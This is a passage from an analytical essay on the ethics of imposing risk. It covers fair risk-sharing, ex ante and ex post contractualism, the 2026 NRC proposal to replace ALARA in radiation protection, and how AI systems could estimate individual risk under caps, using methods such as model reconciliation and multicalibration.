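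Hansson's rule also calls into question the higher dose limit for workers. The usual defence is that workers choose the job and earn more for the danger. Shrader-Frechette and Persson cite studies from the early 1980s in which only white, male, young, unionized and college-educated workers received higher pay for risky work. They add that most uranium miners in the United States were Native Americans from places with high unemployment, who had little choice of other work. The pay data are old and cover risky jobs in general. If the same is true of radiation workers today, an employer could keep someone within the dose limit and still break the rule.

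Hansson's principle of fair risk-sharing sets no numerical limit. An inspector can read a worker's radiation dose from a badge but cannot measure whether a whole society shares its risks fairly. A cap on each person's risk can partly fill this gap, since a fair system would plausibly limit how much risk any one person bears. The principle also supports optimization. Hansson says that good reasons override a person's right not to be exposed to risk without cancelling it. If the right survives, whoever imposes the risk presumably still owes that person a reasonable effort to reduce it. Both rules can therefore be derived from one principle, although it does not determine where the cap should be.

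Klaus Steigleder's theory gives more weight to the people who create risks. In *Risk and Rights* (2012), he argues that everyone also has a right, within limits, to act in ways that put others at risk. He separates activities that cannot be generally prohibited without restricting people's freedom too much from activities that cannot be generally permitted without damaging people's well-being too much. Activities of the second kind need sufficient reasons in each case. Careful driving is a plausible example of the first kind, and venting a toxic gas of the second. A single cap on risk would treat both kinds the same way.

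Publication 138 presents many of the same reasons as a list of values. *The Ethics of Radiological Protection* (2015) had already named the four main ones: doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice and dignity. The first supports reducing the total, prudence supports acting on a risk when the evidence is unsettled, and justice supports restricting individual doses. The ICRP links dignity to personal autonomy, and therefore to letting people take part in decisions about their own exposure. It adds the procedural values of accountability, transparency and inclusiveness.

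A list of values provides no way to decide how much of one to give up for another. Policy A is the best at avoiding harm and the worst at justice, and the list does not settle whether a 1 in 1,000 risk to each of ten people is too unjust. Hansson's rule at least places the burden of proof on the person who wants to impose the risk, who has to justify it to those ten people.

### Judging prospects or outcomes

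Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon, a rule must be justifiable to each person, so it is acceptable if no individual could reasonably reject it. Contractualists compare the strongest individual complaint against each option and don't add up different people's complaints. They would therefore save one person from death rather than any number of people from mild headaches.

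When outcomes are uncertain, contractualists disagree about when to measure a complaint. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) measures it ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Rüger sets out one of Frick's examples, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If death scores 0, a paralysed leg 8 and full health 10, each child's expected score is 8 with the first vaccine and 9.99 with the second. Frick chooses the second because it is in every child's interest.

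The second vaccine looks worse when judged ex post, by what happens to people, because about 1,000 children will die and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Scanlon first took this approach but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article. Frick seems right about the vaccines, since a parent thinking only of their own child would choose the second.

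The two approaches also differ on rotating a dangerous task. Under policy A, rotation cut the highest individual risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.1 in 100,000 and left the expected number of deaths unchanged. On the ex ante view, rotation makes the strongest complaint about 90 times weaker. On the ex post view, it makes no difference, because a death is just as likely and just as bad for the person who dies. Someone who judges by outcomes would need another reason to rotate, such as the value of sharing a burden.

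More is at stake if removing a danger would make everyone somewhat worse off. Suppose exactly one of an employer's workers will die over ten years, and nobody can tell who. Heavy protective clothing would prevent the death but leave every worker with lasting back pain, which lowers each worker's life from 10 to 9.95 on the same scale.

| Workers who share the task | Each worker's expected loss without the clothing | Each worker's loss with it | Ex ante choice | Ex post choice |
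|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Provide it | Provide it |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Do without | Provide it |

One worker dies without the clothing in either plant. The ex ante choice changes only because more people share the risk.

Rüger objects to the ex ante approach with a similar case. A villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and will either kill the one in the weakest box or permanently disfigure the other 25. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, contractualists agree you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has better prospects if the villain kills whoever is in the weakest box (9.62 against 9.52 on Rüger's figures), so Frick's view allows the killing. Rüger sees no reason why opaque glass should matter, and argues that the view lets many small harms outweigh a death, which contractualism was meant to prevent.

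Frick's view also makes the right choice depend on what the decision-maker knows. Rüger imagines a vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children with a particular gene. If the doctors know who these children are, Frick's view forbids using the vaccine, because those children have no chance, but if the doctors have lost the test results, his reasoning permits it. Frick also says the doctors may go ahead without testing if a test to identify the children would be very expensive. An AI system that predicts individual risk would often identify victims who would otherwise be unknown. Under a purely ex ante rule, its designers could make a policy easier to justify by not collecting the data, so they would need a separate duty to find out what they reasonably can.

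Steuwer's thesis on the separateness of persons offers a way to close this loophole. It discounts a complaint only by objective risk, meaning chance that exists in the world rather than the decision-maker's ignorance. If a hidden susceptibility already determines which worker will die, that worker's complaint keeps its full strength. But Rüger doubts that objective chances exist, and an employer could rarely tell how much of a risk is objective.

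The ex ante approach has trouble with compensation too. Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it cannot explain why people who benefit from risky practices owe reasonable compensation to the victims. The worker who is hurt on a fair rota had the same prospects as everyone else, so on this view has no further complaint. Most people would say the employer still owes that worker something, which suggests outcomes matter as well as prospects.

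James's *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents the choice between the two approaches as a dilemma. If people can object to actual outcomes, most public policy becomes hard to justify, because nearly every policy harms someone. If only expected outcomes count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis.

Another case leads Frick to consider total deaths as well as each person's risk. A miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for a rescue, but the same money could reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, even though the safety work would save two lives on average, because certain death gives Jones a stronger complaint than an extra 2% risk gives each of the others. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too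 far by still favoring Jones. He therefore adds a separate principle that takes account of the overall loss of life. Rüger calls this ad hoc and points out that supporters of the ex post approach could add a separate principle too.

John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, considers the conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He similarly concludes that ex ante contractualism captures many of our intuitions but perhaps cannot provide a complete ethics of risk. These concessions are good evidence for keeping both rules because they come from philosophers who set out to do without totals.

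### Adler's case against individual risk

Besides his objection about the number of people exposed, Adler argues that the individual-risk tests used by American agencies are hard to justify on any of the main moral views, including contractualism and theories of rights. His earlier article *Risk, Death and Harm* (2003) says that regulating by this kind of risk "has no normative basis, and should be abandoned".

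He criticizes defining risk as a frequency, such as the share of people with a given exposure who develop cancer. Whether that frequency matches any one person's risk is a problem of estimation. The moral objection is that belonging to a group with a high cancer rate does not by itself make anyone's life worse, so a regulator who cares about people's welfare should use all the available evidence to ask how likely they are to die and how much they would lose.

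Adler cares about how harm is distributed. His *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* applies both utilitarianism and prioritarianism to the regulation of fatal risks. According to Duke Law (2026), he also rejects making protection depend on what people can afford. This criticism applies to the money value α whenever α comes from surveys of what people would pay. On Adler's approach, a planner could protect the worst-off people without capping anyone's risk from a particular source.

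Pairing a cap on each person's risk with optimization answers the complaint that caps ignore how many people are at risk. Many of the American figures are thresholds for action, so a regulator may decline to act on a risk below one in a million, however many people bear it. Below a dose limit, by contrast, the operator still has to look for reasonable reductions. An operator who counts the total risk would deal with the drinking water before the waste dump.

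The complaint about foundations is harder to answer, but a cap does not have to assume that risk itself is a harm. A person who fires a revolver at a sleeping stranger, not knowing whether it is loaded, wrongs the stranger even if the chamber turns out to be empty. Stephen Perry, whose argument Steigleder discusses, holds that imposing a risk can infringe people's rights even though risks are not harms. This argument supports a cap on the risk that the decision-maker has reason to believe each person faces. It gives less support to a cap on risk measured as a frequency in a broad class of people, so Adler's criticism of that measure remains.

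Adler himself partly defends thresholds in *Why De Minimis?* (2007). He finds little basis for low-probability cutoffs in ideal moral theory, which assumes fully rational decision-makers who try to do what is right. But real regulators have limited time and sometimes break the rules. A cutoff can save them effort, though nobody has a good method for telling which cutoffs save enough to justify the mistakes they cause. A clear line can also make violations easier to spot, but Adler warns that compliance with a risk threshold may be hard to check because people can dispute the risk assessment behind it.

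This practical defence is stronger for a worker's dose limit than for a one-in-a-million cancer threshold, because a badge measures the dose, while the cancer risk comes from a model. An AI system's estimate of someone's risk also comes from a model. The system can add up risks easily, so it has little need for a cap to save effort. A cap could still help people outside the company hold the operator to account if they can check the estimates.

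## ALARA in practice, its critics and the 2026 proposal to drop it

Under ALARA, operators must keep reducing doses even after everyone is within the limit, until further reductions are no longer reasonable. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the limits and drop ALARA. American power reactors provide decades of evidence on what the limits and ALARA achieved together, but not on what either would have achieved alone.

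### What happened to doses

Collective dose per reactor peaked at about 8 person-sieverts in 1980, according to the NRC's annual records, and had dropped to about 1 by the mid-2000s. Over the same period, the average dose among workers with a measurable dose fell from about 7 mSv a year to about 2. On the linear model, a reduction of 7 person-sieverts a year prevents about one case of serious harm per reactor every three years.

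The dose limit of 50 mSv a year cannot explain much of this, because the average worker, who received 7 mSv, was already far below it. In its proposal to abolish ALARA, the NRC writes that workers rarely come near the limits because of operators' efforts to manage doses, which are "generally founded on ALARA practices".

That probably overstates the effect of ALARA as a legal duty. Most of the fall in doses came before 1994, when revised regulations turned ALARA from a recommendation into a requirement. The peak was also unusually high because of the modifications that followed the accident at Three Mile Island, and doses would have dropped once that work was finished. Operators also had a commercial reason to shorten maintenance shutdowns, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Shorter, better-planned shutdowns usually mean less time in radioactive areas.

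These explanations overlap, since a manager looking for reasonable reductions will adopt better tools and planning sooner. To separate them, researchers would need similar plants with the same limits but no ALARA, which are hard to find because countries around the world have adopted the principle. The record shows that doses can fall far below a limit at a cost the industry could bear, but not how much they would have fallen without ALARA.

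### Critics on both sides

On paper, ALARA lets the operator stop when the next reduction in dose would cost more than it is worth. In 2021 the NRC explained that an operator complies by taking reasonable measures, and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The agency now says that practice has departed from this. People have come to expect operators to use any available way to reduce a dose, however small the reduction.

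Operators may face enforcement action if they stop reducing doses too early, but the regulator doesn't penalize them for spending too much. In its guidance, the NRC values a person-rem avoided at $5,200 in 2014 dollars, or $520 per person-millisievert. The agency says that what operators will pay varies widely and that their own benchmarks are generally well above this figure, which agrees with the survey of utilities that Engström used. At a risk of 5% per sievert, $520 per person-millisievert amounts to about $10 million for each expected case of serious harm prevented, while a plant that pays $5,000 per person-millisievert spends $100 million per case.

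Most public health programmes could do far more with $100 million, although a utility that saved the money would not necessarily give it to them. Operators with high benchmarks are also paying for things other than health, such as keeping skilled workers from reaching the dose limit. The benchmarks are good evidence that operators use a higher price than the NRC's, but they don't show as clearly that the extra money is wasted.

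Reducing radiation doses too far can also create other risks. When a company closes a nuclear site, removing more of the slightly contaminated soil lowers the dose to future residents, but workers have to dig it up and trucks have to carry it away, which can cause traffic accidents. Proper optimization would count those accidents along with the radiation. The current regulations already let a company leave material in place, under restrictions on how people use the site, if removing more would do net harm.

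Some critics want larger changes than a clearer stopping point. Three petitions in 2015 asked the NRC to abandon the linear model. Among other changes, the petitioners wanted the agency to double the limit for workers to 100 mSv a year, raise the public limit to match, and drop ALARA because they believed low doses were beneficial. The NRC refused in 2021, finding no compelling evidence of a benefit. In 2025 the Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre for nuclear energy, suggested a higher public limit, partly to make people more accepting of radiation. The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, backs the NRC's proposal in its letter *Comments Supporting Replacement of ALARA and Further Review of Radiation Dose Limits* (2026), and asks the agency to reconsider the limits and the linear model too.

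Other critics think ALARA already gives operators too much freedom, because an operator who decides that a further reduction is not worth the cost saves money while other people bear the risk. Sumner and Gilmour made this complaint about krypton. Illinois, California and nine other states made it again in the *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), objecting that the NRC would let operators propose their own emission limits and decide whether it is "cost-justified" to correct a breach.

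Every rule that allows any dose above zero trades some health for money, so the trade alone is not a good reason to reject ALARA. The objection is stronger when the operator also supplies the cost and dose estimates. An operator gains from a high estimate of a shield's cost, and an inspector may not know enough to dispute it. A published price per person-sievert would address the objection that ALARA has no stopping point. It would only partly address distrust of operators, because someone independent would still have to check the costs and doses.

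### What the NRC proposed

The proposal began with an executive order of 23 May 2025, in which President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA as part of a plan to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. The NRC also cites global competition in energy-intensive technologies such as artificial intelligence as a reason for urgency.

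The general limits would stay the same. Instead of ALARA, operators would follow a "graded approach to dose management", in which they take more precautions as doses pass set thresholds. The NRC gives these examples for workers.

| Worker's expected dose in a year | What the employer has to do |
|---|---|
| Any | Survey for radiation, control access, store material properly and post warnings |
| Above 1 mSv | Train the worker in radiation safety |
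| Above 5 mSv | Monitor the worker's own dose |
| Above 50 mSv | Use a special procedure for exceeding the yearly limit |

Nearly all of these duties already exist. They make it less likely that a worker will exceed the limit by accident, but training and monitoring do not in themselves lower anyone's dose. An employer whose workers receive 20 mSv a year, the average limit the ICRP recommends, would already be training and monitoring them. The NRC intends to describe stronger measures, such as shielding and extra planning, in later guidance. The guidance would also let an employer reject a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem, as long as doses stay within the limits or the employer follows a procedure for exceeding them.

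One such procedure has existed since 1991, and no operator has ever used it. The NRC thinks the paperwork deters them. They may also have seldom needed to exceed the limit, because they could add shielding or bring in more workers. The NRC's proposed alternative would be easier to use and would allow a worker with low past doses to receive up to 100 mSv in a year.

For the public, the NRC describes one method it would accept:

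- Below 0.25 mSv (25 millirem) a year, the operator would not have to analyse further reductions.
- From 0.25 mSv up to the limit of 1 mSv (100 millirem), the operator would compare the cost of reductions with their value, using the NRC's price or an equivalent.
- Above 1 mSv, the operator would need the NRC's permission.

Operators could propose other methods. The public limit would also become easier to exceed, and would not be a hard cap in the sense used earlier. An operator can currently ask for a public limit of up to 5 mSv. The NRC would remove that ceiling and consider each request on its merits, though it expects to approve mainly those that are temporary or affect few people.

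The 0.25 mSv threshold applies to one person's dose, regardless of how many people receive it. Suppose a plant gives each of 10,000 neighbours 0.2 mSv a year, a total of 2 person-sieverts, or 200 person-rem. Equipment costing $100,000 a year would halve the doses. At the NRC's price per person-rem, that reduction is worth $520,000 a year, but the operator would not have to consider the equipment because each dose is below the threshold. This case is extreme, because most real neighbours receive much less than the hypothetical person whose dose the operator calculates. But Adler's objection to judging a hazard by individual risk alone still applies.

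### The linear model without ALARA

The NRC kept the linear model because it found no alternative that had scientific consensus and was ready for use in regulation. The executive order had also told it to consider "determinate" limits, which would treat people below them as safe, as the old tolerance dose did. The NRC decided that the science does not support such limits for cancer. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, well below the yearly limit for workers.

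This creates a tension in the proposal, because regulators adopted ALARA when they stopped assuming that doses below a limit were harmless. The NRC says that public health is adequately protected at any dose below 1 mSv a year, and that further reductions are meant to keep a margin below the limit. But on the linear model, those reductions prevent harm even if nobody would have exceeded the limit.

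The two positions are compatible if "adequately protected" means that no individual's risk is too high. The NRC estimates that 70 years at the public limit would add 0.35 percentage points to a person's 20% lifetime risk of dying of cancer. Someone could reasonably call that tolerable, although it is 35 times the lifetime risk that the EPA presumes acceptable in the first step of its benzene rule. The argument leaves out total risk, although the NRC recognises that the same dose does more harm in a larger population and would take this into account when an operator asks for a higher public limit. Below the limit, the cost-benefit test is the main remaining provision that addresses total risk, and for the public it would start only at 0.25 mSv.

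In *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC’s Radiation Protection Framework* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, mainly suggests keeping ALARA and publishing a clear stopping point. They argue that guidance could fix excessive caution and inconsistent inspection without removing the duty. The NRC replies that a clarification would not last, because the word "reasonable" leaves too much to judgement. The NRC may be right about its own inspectors, but the most objective part of its replacement is a price per person-rem, which it could equally well have attached to ALARA.

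### Savings, costs and objections

The NRC expects the full package of changes to save industry about $9.5 million a year, and state regulators and itself about $0.9 million more. The Environmental Protection Network divides the industry's share among more than 17,000 licences and gets about $560 per licence. This counts strongly against the claim that ALARA imposes a crushing burden, at least on existing operators.

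The estimate may omit the benefit that matters most to the NRC, which is faster construction of new reactors. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expects little change at existing large plants but thinks companies that design smaller reactors could move faster with clearer requirements. The Environmental Protection Network asks the agency to name projects that ALARA has delayed, and adds that if the new designs are as safe as their developers claim, they should meet the existing rules more easily. Without examples of delayed projects, nobody can tell whether the benefit is large or close to zero.

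The NRC's draft analysis also leaves harm to health out of its costs. According to the Environmental Protection Network, it lists higher permitted exposure under "benefits", with health effects "of unknown magnitude that is expected to be minimal". Presumably the benefit is the operator's added freedom, but any harm from the exposure should be listed as a cost.

At the NRC's 2014 price of $5,200 per person-rem, the total savings of $10.5 million a year equal the harm from about 2,000 person-rem, or 20 person-sieverts. If the changes raised the country's annual collective dose by more than this rough threshold, the added harm would outweigh the savings the NRC has counted. On the linear model, 20 person-sieverts a year means one expected case of serious harm. In the mid-2000s, workers at about 100 reactors received a collective dose of 1 person-sievert per reactor each year, so a rise of a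 fifth from that level would reach the threshold. Adjusting the price for inflation would lower the threshold.

The NRC expects its remaining standards and the industry's habits to keep doses low, and operators could continue their present programmes. That is plausible for plants that already have the shielding and trained staff. A company designing a new reactor has no such habits, and it can save money by leaving out shielding that would only reduce doses already below the limit. Any increase in doses is therefore more likely to appear in new plants, years after the rule changes.

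The Environmental Protection Network also disputes the claim that the linear model is too cautious at low doses. Americans receive an average of 6.2 mSv a year from natural, medical and other sources, so a threshold for harm would make small added doses harmless only if it were above that level. The group also objects to removing the limit of 0.02 mSv in any hour in places open to the public. An inspector can check that limit with a meter, whereas estimating a yearly dose requires assumptions about how long people stay. The NRC considers the hourly limit redundant, but deleting it works against the reform's aim of making the rules more objective.

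States also object that the proposal would require many of them to remove ALARA from their own regulations, even if they wanted to keep both rules. These states regulate hospitals, factories and other users of radioactive material under agreements with the NRC. The Attorneys General say that 45 days was too short for comments on a change of this size. The NRC had received more than 1,750 comments by the closing date, 31 August. It received 173 on a 2024 proposal for licensing advanced reactors, for which it allowed 120 days.

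### The Energy Department and the final rule

The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the national laboratories and nuclear weapons sites, acted before the NRC. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department dropped ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 and put nothing directly in its place. This goes further than the NRC's proposal, which would replace ALARA with a set of thresholds and a cost test. If the department keeps publishing its workers' doses, they may provide the first evidence of what happens when a well-equipped, experienced operator no longer has a duty to optimize.

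The executive order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue final rules, and the NRC's schedule lists the radiation rule for that date. *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency said in March it was on target. The rule was still a proposal in late August, and the NRC does not appear to have published a final version by early December, though this is uncertain. Under the proposal, a final rule would take effect 30 days after publication, so even a rule published on the deadline would not apply until 23 December.

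### Caps, prices and stopping rules in AI

Removing ALARA would change an AI system's behavior more than a nuclear plant's. Plant managers' professional pride and old habits, along with possible complaints from workers, can keep doses low even after the duty to reduce them is gone. A system that minimizes delay or cost under a cap on risk has no such restraints, so its best plan takes all the risk the cap allows, as long as more risk keeps reducing delay or cost.

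Suppose a delivery vehicle can drive a 5 km route at any of four speeds, all of which keep every pedestrian's risk under the cap. The figures are illustrative. In the last column, a minute of delivery time counts as $0.50 and a serious injury as $2 million.

| Speed | Trip time | Serious injuries per 10 million trips | Cost of time and injuries per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 30 minutes | 2 | $15.40 |
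| 20 km/h | 15 minutes | 5 | $8.50 |
| 30 km/h | 10 minutes | 20 | $9.00 |
| 40 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 60 | $15.75 |

With only the cap and an instruction to be quick, the vehicle drives at 40 km/h and causes twelve times as many injuries as it would at 20. A tighter cap would slow it down, but only to the fastest speed the new cap allowed. If its only instruction is to minimize injuries, it drives at 10 km/h, and would stay in the depot if it could. The NRC's complaint describes ALARA as this kind of minimization, with "reasonably" left out.

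Putting a price on injuries makes the vehicle slow down, but only to a point. It chooses 20 km/h, and would switch to 30 only if the price of an injury were below about $1.7 million. The designer has to defend the price chosen, just as a regulator has to defend α. The cap on each person's risk is still needed, because a plan with a low total cost may put most of the risk on a few people.

Thresholds like the NRC's 0.25 mSv make less sense for software, because it can include small risks with almost no extra computation. Graded precautions are more useful. As someone's risk approaches the cap, a system could record its decisions in more detail or ask a person to approve the plan. The price on risk would still apply at every level.

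The designer also has to check what the system is penalized for in training. If reviewers penalize every near miss but never pointless delay, the system will learn to be more cautious than the stated price requires, much as the NRC says its operators did. If they penalize only late deliveries and breaches of the cap, it will learn to drive at 40 km/h.

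## Estimating one person's risk

A radiation worker's badge records a dose that an inspector can compare with the limit, but no instrument records a probability. A self-driving car has to estimate a pedestrian's risk from a model of how likely a collision is and how badly it would injure them. Afterwards, an observer can see only whether the pedestrian was injured, which isn't enough to tell whether the risk was 5 or 50 in 100,000.

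The badge measures a worker's dose, which regulators convert to risk using the same average risk per sievert for everyone. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same reading therefore count as having the same risk, although the younger worker has more years left in which a cancer could appear. The rule works because regulators decided in advance which differences between people to ignore. An AI system that uses everything it knows about a person has no such convention.

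### One pedestrian, four descriptions

Suppose a country caps each pedestrian's yearly risk of serious injury from delivery vehicles at 10 in 100,000. One pedestrian is a 78-year-old woman who walks only in daylight and has to cross a six-lane road with no signal. The illustrative figures below give last year's injury rates, with 95% confidence intervals, for four groups she belongs to.

| Description | People | Injuries | Rate per 100,000 | Interval |
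|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pedestrian | 10 million | 600 | 6 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Aged 75 or over | 1 million | 140 | 14 | 12 to 17 |
| Also walks only in daylight | 800,000 | 56 | 7 | 5 to 9 |
| Also crosses a six-lane road with no signal | 10,000 | 2 | 20 | 2 to 72 |

She is under the cap in the first and third rows and over it in the second and fourth. Each rate is correct for its group. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, because one person belongs to many groups with different rates and the data do not show which group is the right one. Adler objected on moral grounds to treating a group's frequency as a person's risk, but choosing between several frequencies is also a practical difficulty here. Using the most detailed group does not solve it, because that group had only two injuries and its true rate could be far below or far above the cap.

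Total risk depends much less on how the system describes people. If the system gives everyone the rate for their group, the estimates add up to 600 injuries however it divides the population. But nobody is over the cap when the system uses no variables, and all 1 million older people are over it once the system includes age. An operator could therefore meet the cap by knowing less about people, much as the doctors in Rüger's vaccine case could justify their policy by losing the test results.

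### What an individual risk could be

In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid examines what one person's risk could mean, using the example of the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The usual method is to choose some variables, find people who match Sam on them and use their death rate. If probability means frequency, this requires Sam and the others to be identical in every relevant respect. If it means a personal degree of belief, whoever makes the estimate must have no other information that sets Sam apart. Neither condition is realistic for someone with a detailed record.

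Dawid sees little evidence that the rate would settle down to a "deep" risk as the description became more complete. Such evidence would be hard to collect because the matching group shrinks until only Sam is left. Even a coin toss might become predictable with enough detail about the thumb, the coin and the air, and its probability would then be 0 or 1.

Dawid also tries the reverse, starting with forecasts for individuals and testing them on groups. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is right on average but fails when we check only the odd days. The strictest test checks every subset that someone could pick out using the forecaster's own information. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass, their forecasts must come to agree in the long run. This is the closest Dawid gets to an objective individual risk, but the value still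 depends on the information used. Also, no method can guarantee forecasts that pass, and a forecaster could change the numbers for any finite set of people and still pass.

He suggests basing forecasts on a few simple characteristics, which a statute could specify. This makes the forecasts less specific but easier to test, and a person could still appeal by arguing that the list omitted something relevant. This is good advice for a cap, where a regulator would name the permitted variables along with the harm, the period and the sources. It is worse advice for choosing between options, because a system that has information about the six-lane road should use it to reduce the woman's risk, even if the official estimate leaves it out.

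### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models that use the same variables and are trained on the same data can still give the same person different risks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained a set of 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best model in their set.

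The models still disagreed about individual patients. The share of cases with conflicting diagnoses ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. More accurate models disagreed less. A larger network raised accuracy on the ultrasounds from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of cases on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. But the models also consistently misdiagnosed some patients, so agreement does not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

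Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found less disagreement among 78 scoring systems that predict whether people leaving prisons in Catalonia will return to prison within five years. They tested the systems on 1,881 releases from 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, but the 78 systems did not all agree for about 30% of people, most of whom were close to the threshold between the two predictions.

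Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the systems produces, because an overestimate harms the prisoner. Compared with an ordinary version of the scoring system, this reduced false alarms from 43% to 28% of the people who did not return to prison, but increased missed cases from 17% to 31% of those who did.

With a cap on injury, the exposed person suffers if the estimate is too low, so the same reasoning favours comparing the cap with the highest estimate. The system should still use a central estimate for the total, because the highest estimates would inflate it. However, the highest of 78 estimates will often be an error, and adding models to the set can only make the cap stricter.

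Counting conflicting predictions is also a crude measure for this purpose. It treats estimates of 9.9 and 10.1 in 100,000 as conflicting because they fall on different sides of the cap, but not estimates of 1 and 9, which are both below it. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) describes a better measure, the range of probabilities that well-performing models predict for one person. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give information about performance for specific individuals, and that disagreement between models is a suitable way to measure it.

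### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that if two equally accurate models disagree widely, at least one of them can be improved. Their method, Reconcile, uses the disagreement to correct the models.

1. Find everyone for whom the two estimates differ by more than a tolerance ε. Separate the people to whom the first model gives the higher risk from those to whom the second does.
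2. In each of these groups, compare both models' average estimates with the actual rate in fresh data. The two averages are more than ε apart, so at least one model must be wrong by at least ε/2.
3. Take the largest error, giving more weight to larger groups, and shift that model's estimates for the whole group to remove it.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people.

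Suppose two models disagree about the risk of a complication for a fifth of a hospital's patients. The first model predicts an average risk of 12% for these patients, the second predicts 4%, and 5% of them have the complication. Reconcile lowers the first model's estimate for each of these patients by 7 percentage points, which reduces that model's mean squared error by 0.2 × 0.07², or about 0.001. Every round reduces the error by at least a fixed minimum, and the error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

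In practice, the method finishes quickly. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on data about crime, income, credit and similar subjects. Every run finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800, and the method nearly always eliminated the disagreement.

However, Behzad and colleagues set ε at 0.2, so they counted only differences of more than 20 percentage points. Two models that put a pedestrian's risk at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 would count as agreeing. A cap of 10 in 100,000 needs a tolerance closer to 1 in 100,000. Estimating an injury rate of 10 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in 100,000 takes about a million person-years of data from a single disputed group. A large vehicle fleet might collect that much, but a hospital could not.

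With enough data, Reconcile supports a cap that an operator and a regulator can both apply, because even if they start with different models, they would end up with nearly the same estimates for nearly everyone. Those estimates need not be true. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds that rainfall data could never distinguish: one in which every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another in which God chose half the days at random before the start of time and made rain certain on those days.

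The method also does not help everyone. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, who is among the 1% of people on whom the models still differ and gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. They suggest referring such cases to experts or using whichever estimate is more favourable to Kasey. Under a cap on injury risk, that is the higher estimate. Both options are practical only because there are few such people.

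### Being right on average in many groups

A model is calibrated if, among the people it assigns a risk of 8 in 100,000, about 8 in 100,000 come to harm. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many groups, which may overlap. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide which patients get a follow-up visit. The score can be right for patients as a whole but too high for older patients and too low for those from a particular clinic.

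Correcting one group at a time fails when groups overlap, because lowering the scores of older patients also changes the average at every clinic they attend. Splitting the population into every combination of groups avoids the overlap but leaves too few people in each part. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) checks between 10 and 18 groups in each of its data sets, and 18 overlapping groups produce up to 262,144 combinations. Multicalibration algorithms instead repeatedly find a group with a large error and correct it with the same kind of shift that Reconcile uses.

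Recent methods relax some of the requirements. *MCGrad* (2025) needs no list of groups to find the regions where a model is badly calibrated, and is designed for the scale of large web services. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) calibrates a separate set of possible outcomes for each group and uses the union of these sets. This guarantees a limit on the error in every group, but can be more conservative than necessary.

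Multicalibration supports a cap on group averages. If a multicalibrated system keeps every estimate at or below 8 in 100,000, the actual rate in each group it covers should be no more than about 8, and an inspector can check this by counting injuries. Designers can also include such a cap in a model's training. But in a group with an average of 8, half the people could face a risk of 1 and the other half a risk of 15, which would exceed a cap of 10 on each person's risk.

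A group's average risk limits how many people can be over the cap. If the average is *m* and the cap is *L*, at most a fraction *m*/*L* of the group can have a risk above *L*, because a larger fraction would push the average above *m* even if everyone else had no risk. With an average of 8 and a cap of 10, up to 80% of the group could be over the cap. To guarantee that no more than 1% are, the operator would have to reduce the average to a hundredth of the cap.

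*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) studies confidence intervals for one person's risk that make no assumptions about how risk varies between people. It proves that if the data describe people in such detail that no two share a description, the length of these intervals cannot shrink to zero, however large the sample. A promise that no individual's risk exceeds a cap therefore depends partly on an assumption, such as that people with similar records face similar risks.

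### Why an optimizer picks the underestimates

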